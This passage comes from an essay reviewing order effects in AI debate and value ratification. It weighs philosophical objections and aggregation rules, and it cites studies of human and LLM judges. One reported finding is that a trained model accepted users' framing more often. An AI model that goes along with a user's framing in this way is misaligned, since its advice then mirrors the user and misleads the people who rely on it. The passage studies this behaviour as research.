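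The simulated thinkers in this model worked alone, but people who learn that others have reached different conclusions may reconsider their own. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community in which every member was sure to reach an equilibrium on their own. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

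### Fully informed selves

Philosophers raised similar doubts about idealized values well before anyone proposed AI debate. Richard Brandt had suggested that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1988, David Velleman objected that there are many ways to represent the same facts vividly. A description and a picture can convey the same information and leave a person with different desires, and the facts don't determine which to use. On his view, framing can affect the desires even of people who know everything relevant.

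David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare two lives, a person has to know what each is like to live, as well as the facts available from the outside. If a fully informed self gained this knowledge by living the lives one after another, each life would change how the next one felt. Someone who has already received a terminal prognosis, for example, can't find out what it is like to hear one for the first time. Sobel considered letting the person forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The person would then have to make sense of many conflicting memories at once, and it isn't clear why their reaction should settle what is good for them.

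Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. The traits someone needs to appreciate one life may prevent them from appreciating another, so there may be no single point of view from which a person could fairly compare all the lives they might lead. A version of the person with enough capacities to try might be so different that the original person has little reason to care what it thinks.

If so, a person has many ideal selves. For example, a woman might want good health, close friendships and interesting work, and also have a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in clean technology. If her own desires are the only standard, she might even become a violent saboteur. All these selves know the same facts, and some would be horrified by the others.

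She could follow the ideal self most like her current self. In ratification, this would favor whichever verdict requires the least change. But she would consult an informed self because she might be wrong, so similarity to her current self is an odd reason to prefer one ideal self over another.

The judge's 24 selves, one for each order of the arguments, could also vote. If the judge endorses the prognosis principle in 13 orders, it passes by 13 votes to 11. With three options, majorities could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as happened with the panel choosing between telling, asking and waiting. The result might also mean little to a judge who cannot know how the other 23 selves voted.

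A third possibility is to let the actual person choose which possible self to follow. This leaves the decision to someone who exists and can act on it, and it treats deciding what to value as partly deciding whom to become. The weakness is that by the end of a debate, the judge has already followed one line of argument and begun to adopt the perspective it led to, so one of the possible selves is already making the choice.

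### Why approving of the route afterwards isn't enough

A natural test of a procedure is whether it is self-ratifying, meaning that people who have gone through it approve of it. Suppose a judge hears about self-determination first, endorses the prognosis principle, and then reviews the transcript. They find the speakers honest and the discussion sensible, and are glad to have taken part. But they would probably have said the same if the other route had led them to reject the principle.

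An example from the literature on idealized values involves a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on them. They would now call the change brainwashing, but after reading the book they would call it an insight. Knowing exactly what would happen doesn't help them decide whether their idealized self should have read it, because the person before the book and the person after it disagree, and each judges by their own values.

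A person's approval of a procedure that changed their values is weak evidence in its favor. They have reason to be grateful for the procedure, because without it they would be pursuing what they now see as the wrong things. Even someone turned into a person who cared only about making paperclips could be sincerely grateful. Asking judges afterwards whether they endorse the process is therefore useful mainly for identifying verdicts to discard. A judge who feels pushed gives the developer a reason to discard the verdict, but a judge's satisfaction isn't much reason to keep it.

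Adding another layer of review doesn't solve this. Even if ten copies of the judge spent a thousand years checking every step, someone could still ask why not use a hundred copies or a million years, and whether the reviewers heard their own arguments in a suitable order. Any real review has to stop somewhere, and as in a debate, where it stops can decide the result.

Another test is whether the persuasion would have succeeded whatever its content. If so, it seems less legitimate, because a speaker who could convince an audience of anything isn't giving them reasons. This test supports premise 2, since a pure order effect doesn't depend on content. If self-determination gains ten points by coming first, and distress would have gained the same by coming first, the ten points have nothing to do with either consideration.

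But the test would also rule out things that people rightly regard as their own. Many people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. They don't conclude that the attachment isn't theirs. Similarly, a verdict could still be the judge's own even if the order of the arguments gave no reason for it.

### Routes that teach

Premise 2 is too strong, because people understand the same material better in some orders than in others. A student who takes algebra before arithmetic will understand less than one who takes the same lessons in the opposite order. Likewise, the point about trust may make sense only to a judge who has already heard how patients use bad news to plan. If one order leaves the judge with a better understanding, the resulting verdict deserves more weight, though the order is still no reason for or against the principle itself.

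A difference in understanding could explain some order effects in experiments, such as the one for the trolley switch. It fits the prognosis debate less well, because the four short considerations don't obviously build on one another and every judge has heard all of them by the end. A researcher could also test this explanation by asking judges in both orders to explain the four considerations. If they do so equally well and still reach different verdicts, a difference in understanding is unlikely to be the cause.

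This objection is easy to overuse, because people who favor the principle will tend to think that the order that leads to endorsement is the one that makes things clear. Someone who claims that distress makes sense only once a judge has understood self-determination is already taking a position on how the two considerations relate. The case that an order teaches well is stronger if people who disagree about the verdict can agree that it does.

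Influences on reflection can be divided into pitfalls and judgment calls. Pitfalls are bad if they happen, and a careful enough procedure could avoid them. In a debate, exhaustion and misleading rewording are pitfalls. Judgment calls aren't bad in themselves, but they affect where reflection leads, and somebody has to make them. Examples include choosing which consideration to put first and deciding whether to trust an intuition about a case or the principle that conflicts with it.

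If a judge rejected the principle only because they were too tired to follow the second half of the debate, a developer can discard that verdict and keep the one from the other route. When the routes differ only in judgment calls, neither verdict contains an error that would justify discarding it. The conflict is then harder to resolve, but it reflects less badly on the judge.

### Values that reflection helps to make

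Premise 3 assumes that one of the two verdicts is the person's own, and that the debate may have failed to reveal which. But the person may have held neither verdict before the debate. Research on constructed preferences suggests that people often form a preference while deciding, so a judge who had never thought about AI advisers and prognoses may have had no earlier view on the principle for the debate to reveal.

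Many important commitments are path-dependent. A student who happens to get an inspiring music teacher becomes a musician, but might have become a chemist with a different timetable. Nobody tells the musician that their love of music isn't really theirs. On this view, reflection alone can't determine people's values, so at some point they have to commit themselves. If they do so knowingly, the commitment is theirs even though they could have made a different one.

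How much this helps depends on the person. Someone with firm convictions about truthfulness will hold on to them during the debate, so the order of the arguments should matter less. Someone more open-minded, who is waiting to see where the arguments lead, may reach different conclusions depending on the order. Being open in this way needn't be a mistake, because a person can knowingly accept that their reflection might end in more than one way. It becomes a problem if they held back from forming a view because they believed that enough reflection would reveal a single answer, since they might have approached the debate differently had they known that it might not.

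For one person deciding how to live, this objection seems right. Ratification is harder to defend this way, because someone else chooses the order of the arguments and may choose the same order for everybody. Music teachers and timetables vary, so they push students in different directions, but an AI system that always opened with self-determination would push every judge the same way. In the earlier example, 62% would then endorse the prognosis principle, and it would pass a majority vote. If the system always opened with distress, 48% would endorse it and it would fail. The order would decide the vote even though each judge could truthfully say that they had made up their own mind.

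### Authority from a fair procedure

Premise 4 bases a verdict's authority on its being the person's own, but court verdicts have authority on other grounds. A jury that convicts might have acquitted if the defense had spoken last, and in the Polish experiments the order of the evidence influenced even professional judges. The conviction is still binding, and it has authority because both sides were heard under rules that nobody chose in order to convict this defendant. An honest debate could meet the same conditions.

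Beisbart and colleagues describe a similar choice about reflective equilibrium. A proceduralist thinks people are justified in a view if they reached it by following the right rules, so the judge's endorsement on one route and rejection on the other could both be justified. A consequentialist thinks the rules are only a means of reaching a good end state. Beisbart and colleagues find the consequentialist reading more plausible at first sight and mostly adopt it, but they leave the question open.

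The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between procedures by whether their outcomes have an independent standard to meet. If people freely make a series of fair bets, there is no such standard, so the resulting distribution of money is fair whatever it is. A criminal trial does have a standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a fair trial can get that wrong. If the person judging had a view to discover, ratification resembles a trial, and order effects are a source of error. If not, it is more like the bets. So the objection to premise 4 works best for someone who also accepts the objection to premise 3.

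Even then, the authority is limited. A conviction permits the state to punish a defendant who may be innocent. Similarly, a fair debate might permit a developer to give an AI system the prognosis principle without being good evidence that people would accept it on reflection. Irving and Askell hoped to get that evidence by asking people for their answers in light of an argument.

Courts also hear appeals, partly because fair procedures can produce bad results. A judge who learned that the order of the arguments had decided their verdict on the prognosis principle would have a good case for an appeal. A developer who relied on the fairness of the debate would find it hard to refuse one.

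## Procedures that reveal or reduce the effect

A developer can test for path dependence before relying on a verdict, or run the debate in a way that should reduce it. Few procedures do both. Showing judges the arguments in different orders reveals how much the order matters but doesn't make any judge less sensitive to it. Waiting until the end to ask judges for their opinions may make them less sensitive, but it hides any effect that remains.

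### Different orders for different judges

Counterbalancing means giving different judges the same arguments in different orders, as in the experiment on the prognosis principle. Each verdict may still depend on the order, but the order no longer shifts all the verdicts in the same direction.

The main drawback is the number of judges required. Even with 400 judges, the 14-point gap in the earlier example was uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

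Judges should also give their verdicts before they talk to each other, because the order in which points come up in a discussion could affect those verdicts too. Judging without discussion may not reduce accuracy much. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read an AI debate discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Those questions were factual, though, and a discussion about values might bring up considerations that no debater mentioned.

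### Averaging or agreement

Suppose again that 62% of judges endorse the prognosis principle when self-determination comes first and 48% when distress comes first. Whether the principle passes then depends on the rule used to combine the verdicts.

| Rule | Support in the example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two orders | 55% | Ratified |
| Require a majority in each order | 62% and 48% | Not ratified |
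| Require a majority who would endorse in both orders | Between 10% and 48% | Not ratified |

The average estimates how often a randomly chosen judge would endorse the principle if the order were also random. This is reasonable if order effects are just noise. But an average of 55% could come from a group in which 48% would endorse the principle in either order, or from one in which only 10% would and nearly everyone else would answer differently depending on the order, so that few judges have a settled view.

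Requiring a majority in each order tests whether the group's decision depends on the order, and in this example it does, so the group hasn't adopted the principle. It hasn't rejected the principle either, since 62% endorsed it in one order. Leaving the question open keeps the adviser's current behavior in place, just as an AI that acts only where people's wishes cohere leaves things as they are where they don't. A developer who thinks the current behavior is worse than the principle therefore has a reason to prefer averaging.

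Chance can change the result under either rule. With 200 judges per order, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 50% to 60%, so the average barely establishes a majority. If true support is 48% when distress comes first, about one in four groups of 200 judges would still show a majority.

The agreement rule also gets harder to pass as the number of orders grows. Suppose true support is 55% whatever the order, and a different group of 200 judges hears each order. With two orders, both groups would show a majority 83% of the time. With all 24 orders, every group would show a majority only 11% of the time, so a strict rule would usually block a principle that has majority support and no order effect. Larger groups would help, as would a rule that allows small gaps, provided the developer fixes the limit before seeing the results.

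AI researchers use a form of the agreement rule. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small language model compare pairs of arguments in both orders, and during training they scored a pair as a tie if the preference flipped. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the model had no consistent preference in 33.5% of cases. When it was consistent, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, but only 55% when people rated the two arguments about equally. So the rule filters out many unreliable judgments, but those it keeps may be little better than guesses when people rate the arguments about equally.

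### Choosing which orders count

Averaging over orders doesn't remove path dependence, because someone has to choose the orders. Suppose 56% endorse the principle when self-determination comes first and 42% do when distress comes first. Weighting the two orders equally gives 49%, so the principle falls short of a majority. If three-quarters of the orders start with self-determination, the average is 52.5%, and the principle passes.

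Using every possible order would avoid this choice, but it is rarely practical. Six arguments have 720 orders, and even 20 judges per order would require 14,400 people. A common shortcut is rotation, in which each new order moves the first argument to the end. Six rotations put every argument in every position once, but the first argument still comes before the second in five of them. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies averaging over orders for AI judges, argues that this shortcut is inadequate. Adding the reverse of each rotation balances every pair of arguments, but it still uses only 12 of the 720 orders.

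Another option is to give each judge their own random order. With 400 judges, for any two arguments, about 200 would hear one first and the rest would hear the other first, so the developer could check all 15 pairs for an order effect. An effect that depends on three or four arguments coming in a particular sequence could still go unnoticed.

Even when the order is random, how the arguments are divided affects which is likely to come first. With four considerations about the prognosis principle, distress comes first in a quarter of random orders. If a debater splits distress into two statements, that the news causes severe distress and that nobody can take the news back, one of them comes first in two-fifths of the orders. Some orders also make little sense, such as those in which a reply comes before the point it answers. Excluding those orders affects the average, and so does counting them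 equally.

### Speeches written at the same time

In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round can answer the first and also has the last word. Simultaneous speeches, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, remove this advantage. The researcher can also show simultaneous speeches in either order, whereas swapping sequential ones would put the reply before the speech it answers.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used both formats on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four AI models debated each other in pairs, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, and in five of the six pairings the judge favored the second speaker by more than chance would explain.

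The second speaker may also have had the easier side. The model that spoke first chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with its own view. Models often chose the side that suited the described judge, which left the second speaker defending the first speaker's own view. But the judge had instructions to be objective and did not adopt that outlook. If the models mostly shared views, the second speaker was often arguing for what the judge already favored. Repeating each debate with the sides exchanged would separate the effect of the side from the effect of speaking order.

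The debate format also affects verdicts when the debaters give them themselves. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. The models gave verdicts with reasons and could revise them for up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3% of disputes and Claude in 28%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 usually went along with Claude.

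| How the two models answered | Agreed in the first round |
|---|---|
| At the same time | 66% |
| Claude first | Nearly 90% |
| GPT-4.1 first | 40% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that seeing one other model give a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by nine, but hardly affected Claude. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with this, because a model that ignored the other's answer should have agreed with it about 66% of the time. They also ran each debate only once. Still, the same model seemed to resist the other's verdict in one format and follow it in the other, so a test in one format may be a poor guide to a judge's behavior in another.

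Simultaneous speeches have a drawback too, because nobody answers the final ones. The judge still reads one side first, so the format works best with counterbalancing.

### Letting the judge choose the order

A judge could choose the next topic from a list. This keeps debaters from controlling the order and prevents an AI system from taking every judge through the topics in the same sequence. It may also make the verdict more the judge's own. Experiments on AI debate have mostly fixed the order for the judge, so there is little direct evidence about how well it works to let judges choose.

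Letting judges choose the order of topics probably wouldn't remove order effects. A judge who dreads bad news might ask about distress first, and hearing about it early could strengthen that dread. The order in which topics are listed could also affect the choice, since tired voters on long ballots were more likely to choose the candidate listed first.

Letting judges choose their own order also makes the effect harder to measure. Judges who choose to start with self-determination may endorse it more often because they already favored it. A developer could ask every judge which order they prefer, then give a random half their preferred order and the rest a different one. Comparing judges who had the same preference would show whether getting the order they wanted changed their verdicts.

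### Holding back the verdict until the end

Judges can also wait until the debate is over before giving any opinion, because an interim answer can affect how they respond to later arguments. An interim rating roughly doubled the order effect in the Polish experiment, and *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* reports that asking for interim judgments can make people respond less to later evidence.

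The precaution offers only partial protection, because the Polish participants showed a recency effect even without the question, and a judge can still privately decide early. It also removes Irving and colleagues' check on whether the judge's opinion has settled. A developer could keep the check by asking a random group of judges for interim opinions and excluding their final verdicts from the count.

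### Waiting and asking again

Asking for the verdict again after a delay can identify shifts that wear off. The judge gives one verdict after the debate and another a few weeks later, without hearing the arguments again, and the developer counts only verdicts that match. Students' priorities shifted after they chose between imaginary jobs, but most of the shift faded within a week. The shifts in the Hong Kong chatbot experiment lasted at least two weeks, though, so a two-week delay wouldn't have caught them.

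Waiting is more useful against noise. If 14% of judges switch sides at random between sessions, Birnbaum's simple error rule implies that about 8% of individual verdicts misreport the judge's view. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of judges would report the wrong verdict twice. But by keeping only matching verdicts, the developer loses the 14% of judges who switch, plus any who don't return. The calculation underestimates these repeated errors if judges remember their first answer and repeat it.

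Judges who give a verdict on the day of the debate may repeat it later to stay consistent. Asking them only later would avoid that problem, but the developer then couldn't see whether their views had changed since the debate. Having half the judges answer both times and half answer only later would show whether the first answer affects the second.

The second session could instead present the arguments in the opposite order, and the developer could then count only the judges who endorse the principle in both orders. This takes more of each judge's time.

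### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so a developer might use them to find out which argument orders matter. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated moral conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Some versions also included the user's own opinion or new considerations.

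Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons into separate messages, rather than giving both in one, reversed it in 10–24%. The advice tended to favor whichever reason came last, but order had a reliable effect only when the reasons came in separate messages.

That may not support presenting both sides together. When the reasons came separately, the model gave advice after the first one, so the order effect may come from this interim advice rather than from spacing out the reasons. Tennant and colleagues also didn't measure how often the advice would reverse if they repeated a conversation exactly. Their settings reduce random variation but don't eliminate it, so some of the reversals may be noise. The order may also have conveyed information, because a user who raises an objection late in a conversation may be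 having doubts.

Even an accurate figure for these models might not apply to people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models with earlier human participants on questions about men, women and their professions. Order had no reliable effect on people's answers but had a large effect on those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Models also differ in which position in the order they favor. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models acting as legal judges systematically favored one position. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weak ones answered questions in turn, and the strong model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The judge of the moral debates favored the second speaker, while Liu and colleagues' human judges seemed to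 favor the first.

AI judges might also respond differently from people, because a model doesn't get tired during a long debate and has no relative whose reaction to bad news it might remember. They could still help identify argument orders worth testing on people, since a false alarm would only lead to a small unnecessary experiment.

### When a stable verdict is a poor one

A judge can give the same verdict in every order and still judge badly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments it judged better. They then tested its moral judgments on other material.

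| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was less sensitive to order but more willing to accept a user's framing, and slightly worse at understanding fables. Putting four chosen examples in the original model's prompt had a more extreme effect. Its verdict changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the question. They ran each version of the training only once, and people may not respond to training in the same way. But the results show that a procedure can reduce one kind of path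 dependence while making another worse.

A judge who decides before the debate and ignores everything in it will also pass a stability test, because they will give the same answer in all 24 orders. A panel of such judges would satisfy the agreement rule perfectly, and since people agree with nearly every principle they read, the panel might approve whatever the proposer offers. One safeguard is to ask some judges about a competing principle, such as *an AI adviser gives a patient an unwelcome prognosis only if the patient asks*. If large majorities approve both principles, the judges probably aren't choosing between them.

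A developer can also test whether judges respond to facts that should matter. Tennant and colleagues introduced either a new fact that counted against the model's advice or an irrelevant remark about the weather. The remark had no effect. On a scale from −1 (definitely don't act) to 1 (definitely act), the new facts moved the average advice by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas. In dilemmas about AI agents, Claude Opus 4.6's advice moved only about 0.15 toward acting when the new fact favored acting.

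It's hard to say whether such a small change is stubbornness. In one everyday dilemma, Claude advised a hotel guest to report that the management was exploiting local people. The guest then mentioned that armed guards would search everyone's phones on the way out, and asked whether to drop the idea. Claude told the guest to stay safe for now and report the exploitation from home. Claude kept its main advice but took the new fact into account, and a score for how far the advice moved might not distinguish this from ignoring the guards.
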